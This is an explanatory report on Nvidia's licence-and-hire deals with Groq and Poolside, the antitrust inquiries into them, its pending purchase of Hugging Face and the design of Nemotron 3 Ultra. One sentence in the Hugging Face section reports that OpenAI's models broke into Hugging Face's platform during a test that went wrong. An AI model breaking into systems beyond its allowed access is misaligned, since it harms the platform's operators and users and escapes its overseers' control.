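Jonathan Ross, an engineer who had helped start Google's AI chip programme, founded Groq in 2016. Groq is unrelated to Grok, the SpaceX model family. Groq designed chips for inference and marketed them as fast.

A chip running a language model has to read the weights it needs from memory for every token it generates. With a single user, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the processor spends much of its time waiting. GPU operators therefore serve many users at once. The GPU reads a block of weights and applies it to everyone's next token before moving on to the next block. This keeps the cost per token low but limits how quickly any one user gets an answer.

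Groq's chip, the language processing unit (LPU), stores a model's weights on the processor itself, in memory called SRAM. The first version could read about 80 terabytes a second, roughly ten times as fast as a Blackwell GPU reads its separate memory chips. But SRAM takes up a lot of space, and each LPU held only 230 megabytes. The four-bit version of Beam, at about 250 gigabytes, would fill nearly 1,100 of them.

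Groq's chips therefore suited customers who would pay extra for fast answers. Groq mostly rented them out through its cloud service, GroqCloud, where customers used open-weight models from other developers.

### The Groq deal

On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Nvidia planned to build Groq's chip design into future products, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025). Ross and Groq's president, Sunny Madra, moved to Nvidia. Most of Groq's software engineers and hardware designers also moved, according to the market-data site Barchart. Groq kept its cloud business and appointed a new chief executive.

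The familiar $20 billion price for the Groq deal came from CNBC. Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia expands AI empire with Groq licensing deal, poaching startup's top execs* noted that neither company had commented on it. Nvidia's annual report has a lower figure. TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) summarises it as $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion within a year, for a total of $17 billion.

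The other $3 billion may be pay and shares for the people who moved. Accountants normally treat such payments as wages, not as part of the price, if staff have to stay in their jobs to earn them. CNBC's figure may also have been wrong. Nvidia had nearly finished paying by 26 July, when it still owed $986 million (Nvidia, 2026).

Even $17 billion is a high price for a non-exclusive licence. Three months earlier, investors had put $750 million into Groq at a valuation of $6.9 billion, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Absorbs Another Rival for $20B, Boosting Decentralized AI*. Nvidia paid about two and a half times that valuation without getting the cloud business. Groq can still license the same design to a competitor, although without most of the engineers who understood it.

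Nvidia seems to have accounted for the deal as the purchase of a business. The balance sheet in its August filing lists only $528 million of patents and licensed technology for 25 January 2026, a month after the deal, which is too little to include a $17 billion licence. Goodwill, however, was $20.8 billion, up from about $5.2 billion a year earlier. Goodwill is what a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of the separate assets it can identify, and a company can record it only when it acquires a business. Under accounting rules, a team and the technology it works on can count as a business even if no shares change hands. Nvidia therefore probably recorded most of the Groq price as goodwill.

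Nvidia put the technology to use quickly. Huang wrote in an internal email that CNBC obtained that the company would add Groq's fast-response processors to its data-centre designs, according to Barchart. By August 2026 Nvidia had announced that Groq 3 LPX, an inference product, was in full production. A new chip usually takes two years or more to reach that stage, so Groq had probably done most of the design work before the deal.

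Groq is now mainly a cloud company. Dina reports that it raised $650 million after the deal and by August had closed a $350 million round at a $3.5 billion valuation, with Nvidia among the investors. That is about half Groq's valuation in September 2025. Its earlier shareholders have probably still done very well, provided most of Nvidia's $17 billion reaches them.

### Poolside and its Model Factory

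Poolside spent three and a half years building models for writing software. Its Laguna models, like Beam, use a mixture-of-experts design. Distill Intelligence's *Poolside announces deployment on Dell AI Factory with NVIDIA* collects headlines that describe two of them. Laguna XS.2, Poolside's first open-weight model, has 33 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Laguna M.1 has 225 billion parameters, with 23 billion active, the same active count as Beam. Poolside launched it as a closed model.

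Nvidia could download Poolside's Laguna XS.2 model for free, but in August 2026 it agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Model Factory, the software Poolside used to make its models. The encyclopedia article *Poolside AI* describes Model Factory as a system that automates the whole process of building, training and evaluating large models. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff, who would work on Nemotron, and invested $1 billion in the company.

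Such a system is valuable because developing a model takes a huge number of experiments. To find out whether more mathematics in the training data would make a model better at programming, a team has to prepare the new mix of data, find free GPUs, train a small model, restart training when a machine fails, test the result and compare it with earlier attempts. With a system like Model Factory, an engineer specifies the change and software carries out most of these steps. Model Factory also streams data to the training machines during a run, so engineers shouldn't have to build a complete new dataset for every mix they want to try.

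Poolside ran 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month this way, according to the training company Enterprise DNA. That is roughly 330 to 660 a day, far more than a startup's engineers could set up by hand. Most of the experiments must have been small, since a full training run occupies thousands of GPUs for weeks. Reflection worked much the same way on Beam, so it presumably has comparable software.

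Nvidia could probably have written similar software for much less than $6 billion. Poolside wrote its own in a few years, and its big funding round before the Nvidia deal raised $500 million. Nvidia was more likely paying to save time and to get people who already knew how to use the software. If the software were worth nothing, the fee would come to $55 million for each of the 109 people.

### The lost chip cluster

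Poolside made the deal after failing to pay for enough chips. Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* relays the founders' account from a letter to shareholders that The Wall Street Journal reviewed. At the end of 2025, Poolside had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 GPUs that would start running in January 2026. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster.

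The fundraising seems to have begun before those six weeks. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that Poolside was raising $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. According to a summary of that report by the technology site Dataconomy, Poolside already had commitments of more than $1 billion, including about $700 million from existing investors. Poolside probably found roughly half of the money in the autumn and then ran out of time to find the rest.

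Nvidia was one of the investors. According to Dataconomy, it planned to invest $500 million, or $1 billion if Poolside raised the rest of the money. Investors often set conditions like this to avoid becoming the main backer of a half-funded company. But the condition meant that Poolside would not get the second $500 million if it fell short, which was when it would need the money most.

Nvidia could have afforded to cover the whole shortfall, which was less than $1 billion if the commitments held. About eight months later, it agreed to pay seven times that for the licence and a stake. There is no evidence that Nvidia planned this as a squeeze, though it may look like one. Other investors also declined to fill the gap.

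The cluster Poolside lost was nearly four times the size of the one Reflection used for Beam's reinforcement learning. Poolside could run thousands of small experiments without it, but would have struggled to apply the results to a model large enough to compete with the leading ones.

Poolside had also planned its own computing capacity through Project Horizon, a two-gigawatt data-centre campus in Pecos County, Texas. The project started its first phase in October 2025 but ran into trouble too, and Poolside later held talks with Google and other cloud providers about reviving it, according to a headline in Distill Intelligence.

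### Who gets the money, and what is left of Poolside

Poolside plans to distribute Nvidia's $6 billion licence fee to its investors. Nvidia paid another $1 billion for new shares, so Poolside can spend that money on research and computing.

Poolside's investors are doing well even though the company could not pay for its chips. Its $500 million round in 2024 valued it at about $3 billion, so the licence fee alone is twice what the company was worth then. An investor from that round who still held the same percentage would get back about twice their money and keep their shares, though later share issues and any tax on the fee would reduce this. Nvidia also invested in that round, so it should get a little of its fee back.

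Nvidia's $1 billion investment values Poolside at $12 billion pre-money, but it is unclear whether that includes the $6 billion Poolside is about to hand out. If it does, Nvidia valued the rest of the business at only about $6 billion. If it doesn't, Nvidia valued Poolside without the 109 people as highly as investors had been prepared to value it with them in October 2025. Nvidia was also paying for the licence, so its valuation is weak evidence of what an outsider would pay.

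Poolside's three founders, including chief executive Eiso Kant, are staying. The magazine Open Source For You reports that they will lead separate research projects and can license Model Factory to others. They have $1 billion of new money, but it would cover less than seven months of computing at the rate Reflection pays SpaceX. They also have to replace much of their research team while Nvidia uses the old team and the same software to build competing models.

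Nvidia did not buy the company, but it offered jobs to 109 people, so the founders' claim that the deal was neither an acquisition nor an acqui-hire is only partly convincing.

| | Groq | Poolside |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | Inference chips | Coding models |
| Date of deal | December 2025 | August 2026 |
| Licence fee | $17 billion ($20 billion in early reports) | $6 billion |
| Valuation at last completed round before the deal | $6.9 billion | About $3 billion |
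| Staff who moved or got offers | Chief executive, president and most engineers | 109 employees |
| What stayed | Cloud business, under a new chief executive | Three founders, Model Factory and the Laguna models |
| Nvidia's investment in what was left | Part of a $350 million round | $1 billion |
| Value of what was left | $3.5 billion | $12 billion pre-money |

### Which deals need advance notice

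The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the main US law on merger notification, requires companies to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before one of them buys enough of another's voting shares or assets. The threshold was $126.4 million when Nvidia made the Groq deal and rose to $133.9 million in February 2026. For deals of up to roughly $500 million, whether the companies must file also depends on their size. Above that, nearly every purchase of shares or assets needs a filing unless an exemption applies.

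If one of the agencies is worried during the 30-day waiting period, it can demand many more documents, which typically adds months. An agency that objects to a merger has to persuade a court to block it or get the companies to agree to changes.

The $17 billion price of the Groq deal was more than 130 times the threshold, but price matters only if the buyer acquires shares or assets. Lawyers generally treat an exclusive licence as a purchase of assets, because the owner gives up the right to use the technology or license it to anyone else. A non-exclusive licence generally does not count, because the owner keeps those rights. Job offers do not count either, since a company does not own its employees. A deal that combines a non-exclusive licence with job offers may therefore need no filing, whatever its price.

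If companies structure a deal to avoid filing, a rule lets the agencies ignore the structure and apply the law to the deal's substance. That purpose is hard to show because companies also choose licences for other reasons, such as avoiding a startup's debts or leaving out a business they do not want. Nvidia may have had little use for Groq's cloud service, which competed with some of Nvidia's customers.

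The fines for failing to file are small for Nvidia. The maximum is a little over $53,000 a day, so a violation lasting from late December 2025 to early December 2026 would cost at most about $18 million. Nvidia makes that much profit in under 40 minutes at its October-quarter rate.

The agencies can also challenge a deal that needed no filing. The Clayton Act of 1914 bans acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, and it applies after a deal closes as well as before. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans monopolisation by any means, so it could cover conduct that does not count as an acquisition. A court can order a company to sell what it bought, or perhaps to license the technology to competitors.

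Winning such a case years after the deal is hard. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and lost in November 2025. A licence-and-hire deal would be especially hard to undo, because a judge could cancel Nvidia's licence but could not order Groq's engineers back to their old jobs.

Countries differ on what counts as a merger. In 2024 the British competition authority decided that Microsoft had entered a merger when it hired most of Inflection AI's staff and took a licence. It then cleared the deal because it did not expect much harm to competition.

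Nvidia may have had to file with US antitrust agencies for its $1 billion investment in Poolside, though not for the licence or the job offers, because share purchases count towards the filing requirement. The money bought about 7.7% of the company, on top of whatever Nvidia already held. Even if the total is below 10%, the exemption for passive investors may not apply, because the agencies generally doubt that a competitor can be passive, and Nvidia also develops models.

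### The Justice Department inquiry

Democratic senators were the first politicians to attack the Groq deal publicly. In February 2026 Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal asked the Justice Department and the FTC to look into "reverse acqui-hires" by large technology companies, including Nvidia's deal with Groq. They also cited Google's $2.4 billion deal in July 2025 with Windsurf, a startup that made an AI coding assistant. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and research team and took a non-exclusive licence, and another startup, Cognition AI, bought the rest of the company.

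On 19 March Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Huang for more information. They said Nvidia appeared to have structured the deal "to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s $20 Billion Groq Deal Queried by Warren, Blumenthal* (2026). Their letter also cites a CNBC article where an analyst suggested the structure kept a "fiction of competition alive". A few days later, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that the agencies could still review such deals under antitrust law even without advance notice from the companies.

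On 9 September 2026, The New York Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Justice Department was already investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust review. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) said that the department opened the investigation soon after the December announcement and had since sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Khanna and The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* both relayed from the Times that the department could seek a fine if it found wrongdoing, but would probably not make Nvidia undo the deal.

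Several facts suggest that the deal was effectively a purchase. Nvidia paid far more than Groq's latest valuation, took most of the engineers and apparently booked the price as the purchase of a business. The accounting is the weakest evidence of the three, because accountants and merger lawyers define such a purchase differently. But Groq still owns its technology, runs a working cloud service and has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Nvidia's internal emails and board papers from before the deal would be much better evidence of its purpose, and the department can now ask for them.

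It is unclear whether the deal harmed competition. Groq was small, and Nvidia still competes in inference with AMD, Cerebras and its largest customers' own chips. But inference is where Nvidia faces the most competition, and Groq's chip differed from a GPU in a way that mattered to some buyers. A regulator could reasonably worry about a dominant company absorbing small challengers one at a time, even if none was yet a serious threat.

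Nvidia responded publicly that the Groq deal showed "the American system working as designed" and that it benefited consumers as well as entrepreneurs. This defends the deal's results but does not address whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid a filing. In its quarterly report two weeks before the Times story, Nvidia mentioned government inquiries only in general terms in its note on legal matters and said it did not expect a material effect on its finances. That is believable if a fine is the likely penalty.

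On 12 October, Constantin still described the investigation as open. Nvidia had agreed to the Poolside deal in August, months after the investigation began. If Nvidia knew about the investigation by then, its lawyers evidently thought that licensing technology and hiring staff was still worth the risk. Poolside was also a safer target than Groq, because it did not make chips and its founders stayed.

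## Hugging Face, the model-sharing site Nvidia agreed to buy

Most developers of open-weight models publish them on Hugging Face, and most users download them there. The $12.93 billion agreement would be Nvidia's largest purchase of a whole company. It differs from the Poolside deal and a possible Reflection deal because Hugging Face mainly distributes models that others have trained.

### What Hugging Face does

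The French entrepreneurs Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf founded Hugging Face in 2016 and based it in the United States. Its first product was a chatbot for teenagers. According to SiliconANGLE, it released a free framework for building AI applications two years later and opened its model-hosting site in 2020.

Each model on the site has a page with its weight files, a history of changes and a "model card" in which the developer explains what the model is for and how to run it. Anyone can open an account and upload a model. Datasets have similar pages, and small applications called Spaces let visitors try a model in a web browser.

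Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counted over 18 million users and 200,000 companies on the site. It hosts more than 3 million models, half a million datasets and a million applications. Many of the models are fine-tuned or compressed variants of a few popular ones, uploaded by users.

Hugging Face also writes free software libraries. The best known, Transformers, contains the code to run hundreds of model designs. A programmer types one line with a model's name, and the library downloads the weights and gets the model ready to use. The Italian software company noze points out in *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* that this software downloads from Hugging Face's own address unless the user changes a setting. Few people have a reason to change it, so a great deal of AI software fetches its models from the site.

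The third service is for people who do not want to run a model themselves. Their program sends a request to Hugging Face, which forwards it to a company running the model and passes back the answer. Users can pick the company or let Hugging Face choose, for instance by speed or price. Some of these companies, such as Groq and Cerebras, use their own chips instead of Nvidia's.

Most of this is free, but Hugging Face earns money from subscriptions, private storage and rented computing. Artificial Studio's *Nvidia bought Hugging Face and promised not to touch it. In writing* (2026) cites a report by The Information that puts this revenue at a rate of about $150 million a year. Nvidia's revenue reaches that amount in about three hours.

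Buying Hugging Face, unlike buying Reflection, would give Nvidia control over how people find, download and run other developers' models. Hugging Face has trained some small models of its own, but few people go there for them, so the purchase would not give Nvidia a leading model. It also would not let Nvidia decide whether anyone releases the next one, because developers keep the rights to their models and can publish them elsewhere.

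### The agreement of 3 September 2026

In late 2025, Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia at a $7 billion valuation because it wanted to stay independent, according to a Financial Times report that Artificial Studio cites. Investors had valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023.

Less than a year later, Delangue offered Nvidia the whole company. Huang wrote that he was honoured that "Clem came to me", and Delangue gave the same account on CNBC. Delangue said the company had concluded over the summer that open-source AI was at a turning point and needed more money and visibility than Hugging Face could provide alone. Huang confirmed there were other bidders. One was reportedly the business-software company Salesforce, and SiliconANGLE reported early on that Nvidia joined only after Salesforce had shown interest. Both accounts can be true, because Salesforce's interest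 would have given Delangue a reason to approach Nvidia.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's platform during a test that went wrong. Delangue blamed engineering mistakes at Hugging Face. He said his team had dealt with the attack using Nvidia's version of a Chinese open model because they could not use closed models. The episode may have made a richer owner more attractive, though Delangue presented it as an argument for open models.

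The exact price, $12,930,300,000, looks like a joke, because it is 100,000 times 129,303, the number computers use to identify the hugging-face emoji the company is named after. About $11.9 billion goes to shareholders, and up to $1 billion in Nvidia shares is for employees who stay, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

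The shareholders' part of the price is about 80 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue, or $660 per user. Microsoft paid $7.5 billion for the code-sharing site GitHub in 2018, or about $270 for each of its 28 million users. Hugging Face's current business cannot justify its price, so Nvidia must expect the site to be worth much more to a chipmaker than it is as a standalone business.

Hugging Face's own statement that day was a post on X in which Delangue described an "intention to join forces". He said Nvidia had committed to keeping the platform open, independent and "compute agnostic", meaning it would not favour any maker's chips. The German broadcaster DW reported that all three founders and the entire staff would join Nvidia. Delangue told CNBC that he wanted to reach 100 million users.

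"Independent" is the least convincing of Delangue's three words. Huang promises an open platform in his post but never calls it independent, and a company whose whole staff works for Nvidia will be independent only as long as Nvidia allows it.

### The neutrality promises

Nvidia made its promises about Hugging Face on 3 September in a post by Huang on the company blog and, more briefly, in an SEC filing. In the filing, Nvidia commits to keep the platform open in line with Hugging Face's existing practices, let people upload and download the models and datasets they choose, and support other chipmakers.

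Neither document is a contract with the site's users. Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors, so Nvidia could be liable if it never meant to keep the promises in the filing. But if it meant them in 2026 and changed its mind in 2029, investors would struggle to prove fraud, and a developer who lost business would probably have no claim under the filing. The FTC can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and has done so over broken privacy promises, but enforcing a promise in a blog post this way would be slow and uncertain.

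The promises would be much stronger if a competition authority made them a condition of approving the purchase. In 2020 China let Nvidia buy the networking company Mellanox on conditions that included supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those conditions, which Nvidia disputed. The finding came during a trade dispute with the United States, so it may reflect politics as much as Nvidia's conduct, but it shows that such conditions can have consequences years later.

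Huang wrote that nobody would need Nvidia's computing to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks whether executives keep their word, notes that this promise is missing from the SEC filing and treats it as Huang's personal statement. That reading is a little too strict because the promise also appears on Nvidia's official blog, but it still has the least legal weight of the promises.

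Nvidia is unlikely to break it openly. Users would notice a hardware requirement within hours, and many would leave. Nvidia could more easily keep rival chips available while making its own the default. For example, the page for launching a model could list Nvidia machines first, or the site could start to favour companies with Nvidia chips when it automatically chooses one to run a model. Nvidia also owns shares in some of these companies, including the cloud company Together AI.

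Outsiders could test for this by sending the same few thousand requests every month, letting Hugging Face choose which company handles each one, and recording the choices. If the share going to Nvidia-based companies rose while their speed and prices stayed the same, Hugging Face would need to explain why.

Huang promised to keep supporting open-source and open-weight models "from every model builder", and the filing makes a similar commitment on uploads and downloads. A lower search ranking for a competitor's models would be much harder to spot than a ban. Visitors find models through search results and trending lists, and Nvidia would own these rankings while its own models compete in them. By Huang's count, Nvidia has published more than 500 models and 250 datasets on the site, more than any other contributor.

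The site publishes download and "like" counts, so researchers could check whether Nvidia's models start to rank higher than their popularity explains. Such a result would only be a reason to ask for an explanation, because Hugging Face may also change its formula for good reasons, such as stopping people from buying fake likes.

The US government could also force Nvidia to break this promise. Nvidia warned investors that restrictions on open-source AI or on models from China could hurt the business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. Chinese models are a large part of the site's appeal, and one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, became its most-liked model on 16 September.

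**Support for many clouds and chips.** Huang promised that developers could keep using the site with several clouds and several kinds of accelerator (GPUs and other chips built for AI). In the filing, the promise is to support "other silicon vendors". "Support" is vague. Hugging Face maintains extra libraries that help models run on chips from AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon, and Nvidia could keep all of these online while assigning fewer engineers to them.

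Such neglect would at least be visible, because the code is public. Anyone can see how often engineers update a library, how long bug reports go unanswered and how many days pass before a new model runs on AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. A fair comparison needs figures from before the takeover, since new models often work best on Nvidia chips already. It would also have to account for the code that rival chipmakers write themselves.

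Noze suggests simpler technical checks of whether users can still point the software at a copy of the site and whether developers can still put instructions for any company's chips on their model cards. The instructions matter because a person who copies only the weights may lose hours working out how to run them. The model card for GLM 5.3, for instance, explains how to run the model on Huawei's Ascend chips.

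Huang's post does not mention what Nvidia may do with information about the site's users. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Nears $12.9B Deal for Hugging Face, Escalating AI Ecosystem Strategy* argues that Nvidia would see which model designs and sizes were becoming more popular, often months before customers ordered GPUs for them.

Public download counts already show some of that information, but who downloads which models is more sensitive. Nvidia's sales staff would find it useful to know, for example, if engineers at a large cloud company began downloading many models adapted for AMD's chips. Unlike a change in ranking or software, this use of data would be almost impossible for outsiders to detect. If an authority wanted only one binding condition, it should probably ban sharing user data with Nvidia's chip business, with an independent monitor to check compliance.

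### Reactions

Financial analysts mostly liked the deal. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives told Fortune (2026) that the price reflected the scarcity of "the Hugging Face asset", and there is no other site of this size to buy. Morningstar's *Nvidia* called the purchase a wise offensive and defensive move but forecast no material effect on Nvidia's results. These judgements concern the deal's value to Nvidia's shareholders, who might benefit even more if the site quietly favoured Nvidia chips.

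Technology writers and industry analysts were more cautious. HotHardware's *It's Official* described an early worry that Nvidia would make the platform favour CUDA and its own hardware. Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* reported that analysts were watching whether the site would stay open. StorageReview emphasised that Nvidia was gaining control of an important channel to developers as competition spread beyond GPUs.

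Artificial Studio described developers' reaction as mixed rather than hostile, and credited the detail of Huang's promises. The company sells AI tools and gives no survey or count, so this is only an impression. Noze, which installs open-weight models for clients, advised companies to keep their own copies of the models they depend on, record the exact version and check that nobody has altered the files. Companies should arguably have done this already, since any single site can fail or be attacked.

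SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) points out that part of Nvidia's money will go to rival chipmakers AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which invested in Hugging Face's last funding round. At $11.9 billion, they would get back up to about two and a half times what they paid in 2023. That gain is small for companies of their size and hardly makes up for a competitor owning a site where their customers get models. Artificial Studio reports that several analysts expect AMD, Intel and the big cloud companies to respond by funding alternatives.

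Where developers of competing models publish is the best evidence so far of how they view the purchase. Reflection published Beam on Hugging Face six weeks after the announcement. But Nvidia owns part of Reflection and was in talks with it, so that choice reveals little about developers with no such ties. Those developers also have little reason to leave before the purchase closes. A better test would be whether they begin to publish on other sites before Hugging Face.

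Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, said regulators should welcome the deal because power in AI is becoming concentrated in closed models and an open platform counters that. A stronger Hugging Face would probably help small developers compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. But competition authorities will also look at chips, where Nvidia is already dominant, and the deal could reduce competition there even if it increases competition among models.

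### The Arm precedent

In 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion. Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm complained to regulators. In December 2021, the FTC sued to stop the purchase, which authorities in Britain, the European Union and China were also examining. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal two months later.

Regulators had two main fears. The first was **foreclosure**, which means harming a rival by denying or worsening its access to something it needs. Nvidia's competitors needed Arm's designs to make their own chips, and Nvidia could have charged them more, delayed new designs or developed Arm's technology to suit itself. The FTC also feared that Nvidia would learn the secret product plans that customers shared with Arm.

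Nvidia also made promises when it tried to buy Arm, saying it would keep licensing Arm's designs to everyone and treat customers neutrally. The British competition authority concluded in 2021 that promises about future behaviour would not solve the problem, partly because they are hard to monitor. That is a bad sign for Nvidia if regulators see Hugging Face the same way.

The fear about confidential information carries over quite well to Hugging Face's user data, but the fear about foreclosure less so. As noze notes, Arm's designs go into competing chips, whereas Hugging Face is a downstream distribution channel. AMD can design, manufacture and sell a GPU without Hugging Face, but a company that had built its chips around Arm would have needed years to redesign them and rewrite the software.

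Leaving Hugging Face is also much easier. A developer can put the same weight files on its own server or on another site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, within a day, and a user can redirect the software by changing the download address. But developers publish on Hugging Face to reach its users, who go there for the models, so a rival site has to attract both groups at once. Nvidia therefore has some room to favour itself before people leave, though far less than it would have had with Arm.

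Microsoft's purchase of GitHub may be a closer comparison. Like Hugging Face, GitHub was a free site that developers everywhere relied on, and its buyer competed with many of its users. The European Commission approved that deal without conditions in 2018. GitHub remained open and popular, though Artificial Studio argues that it led a huge number of developers to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Hugging Face seems most likely to stay open to everybody too, while using Nvidia's products through it gradually becomes the easiest choice.

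### Where the purchase stands

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed as of 4 December 2026. Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The deal needs regulatory approval first, and no authority has publicly attached conditions.

The US Justice Department is examining the deal. Stan (2026) relayed on 28 October, in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, that officials were asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use the site to hurt rivals. Reuters had two sources, and CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

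The questions are part of a wider investigation into Nvidia that began under President Biden. It also covers Groq and two software companies that Nvidia bought, Run:ai and SchedMD, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. Officials are reportedly asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Evidence of that would hurt Nvidia's case over Hugging Face by suggesting that Nvidia uses a strong position in one market to push its products in another.

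*輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reported that at the end of October the department had neither challenged the deal nor publicly issued a "second request" for more documents. This is weak evidence of an easy review, since the department does not normally announce such requests. Officials were still asking questions eight weeks after the announcement, which is longer than the usual 30-day waiting period. The companies may have filed late, or the review may have gone beyond its first stage.

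The department declined to comment on the deal but said it would continue to prioritise the advancement of "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. This suggests it is not eager to sue Nvidia, the country's leading AI chipmaker.

The specialist news service MLex predicted in *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* that the site's neutrality between chips would be the central issue for both US and EU reviewers. Hugging Face may be too small for an automatic EU review. The usual tests require at least two of the merging companies to have sales of €100 million or more inside the EU, and Hugging Face earns only about $150 million worldwide. The European Commission could still examine the deal if a member country with the power to review it referred it. The Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai that way in 2024, after a request from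 Italy, and approved it without conditions. France has a separate antitrust investigation into Nvidia's conduct.

Huang's resignation on 11 November tested the promises. Delangue called the news "really sad" on X and promised to keep fighting for open-source AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) asked whether Nvidia's commitment to open models would outlast him. The company had made the promises in the SEC filing, and they did not change, but the promise not to require Nvidia hardware had rested largely on Huang's word. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, and he returned to work on 1 December. Delangue said the leadership changes had not derailed the deal.

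## Nemotron, the models Nvidia builds itself

Nvidia had been publishing language models under the name Nemotron for nearly three years before it licensed Poolside's software. The first came out in November 2023 with 8 billion parameters, according to *LLM Info*, Nvidia's reference page on the family. A 340-billion-parameter model called Nemotron-4 followed in June 2024, and developers still cite it as a tool for generating training data. It is unrelated to the Nemotron 4 family that Nvidia is developing now.

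From September 2024 Nvidia mostly built its models by training Meta's Llama models further to reason better. This skips the most expensive stage of training but ties the developer to another company's design. In August 2025 Nvidia released a 9-billion-parameter model it had designed and trained from scratch. It has built its main Nemotron models itself since then, although a few specialised Nemotron models still start from Google's or Alibaba's weights.

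Nvidia launched the current generation, Nemotron 3, on 15 December 2025 with Nano, the smallest of three planned sizes (NVIDIA, 2025). Super followed in March 2026. In *Open-Source Speed Demon*, the education company DeepLearning.AI called it the first leading open-weight model from the United States since Llama 4. Ultra, the largest, came out in June. Nvidia has since added smaller models under the 3.5 label, including Lightning in August and Bolt. Bolt has 74 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, according to Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*.

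### How Nemotron 3 Ultra works

Ultra is a mixture-of-experts model, like Beam, and has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. It has 48 expert layers with 512 experts each, and a router picks 22 experts in each layer for each token. The dimensions in Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), imply that the experts hold about 515 billion parameters and that each token uses 22 billion of these. The other 33 billion active parameters are in parts of the model that every token passes through. Beam has only about 8 billion parameters in such parts, which is the main reason it needs so much less arithmetic per token than Ultra.

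Ultra can use so many experts because it compresses each token before sending it to them. The model represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. It shrinks the list to 2,048 numbers, runs it through the experts and expands the result. Each expert can then be a quarter of the size, and the GPUs have less data to pass to one another. Nvidia estimates that this allows four times as many experts for the same amount of computing.

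Ultra's other unusual feature is that it mainly uses Mamba layers, rather than attention layers, to handle earlier text. An attention layer stores information about every previous token and looks back through all of it to produce the next one, so a long document takes up a lot of memory. A Mamba layer keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. The summary loses details, and an agent may need one exact line from a file it read an hour ago, so Nvidia kept some attention layers for looking things up.

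Nvidia trained Ultra on 20 trillion tokens. The first 15 trillion covered a wide range of material, about half of it from the web, and the last 5 trillion came from better sources. The run failed twice. One failure came after about 8 trillion tokens, when the model's prediction errors suddenly rose. The engineers traced this to a change in how they added up some of the training adjustments. They had switched from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers to send less data between GPUs, and the smallest adjustments were lost in rounding. They went back to an earlier copy of the model and restored the 32-bit arithmetic.

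Nvidia's researchers never found the cause of the second failure, at around 16 trillion tokens. They could prevent it by going back to 15 trillion tokens and gradually making the adjustments to the model's weights smaller from there, which normally happens only near the end of training. So they shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

In the next stage, Ultra trained on a good deal of output from Chinese models. DeepSeek's models produced worked answers to science, mathematics and programming problems, and most of a set of 370,000 practice conversations on command-line tasks. MiniMax and GLM produced example web searches, and Alibaba's Qwen wrote many of the legal questions. Developers often train on other models' output, and open weights make this easy. But using Chinese models is slightly awkward for Nvidia, whose vice-president for open models, Kari Briski, called open models essential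 to American leadership, according to IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026).

### Training in four bits

Nvidia did most of Ultra's main training run in NVFP4, its own four-bit number format. This is the design choice that most obviously suits Nvidia's hardware. Developers usually train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and compress the models afterwards.

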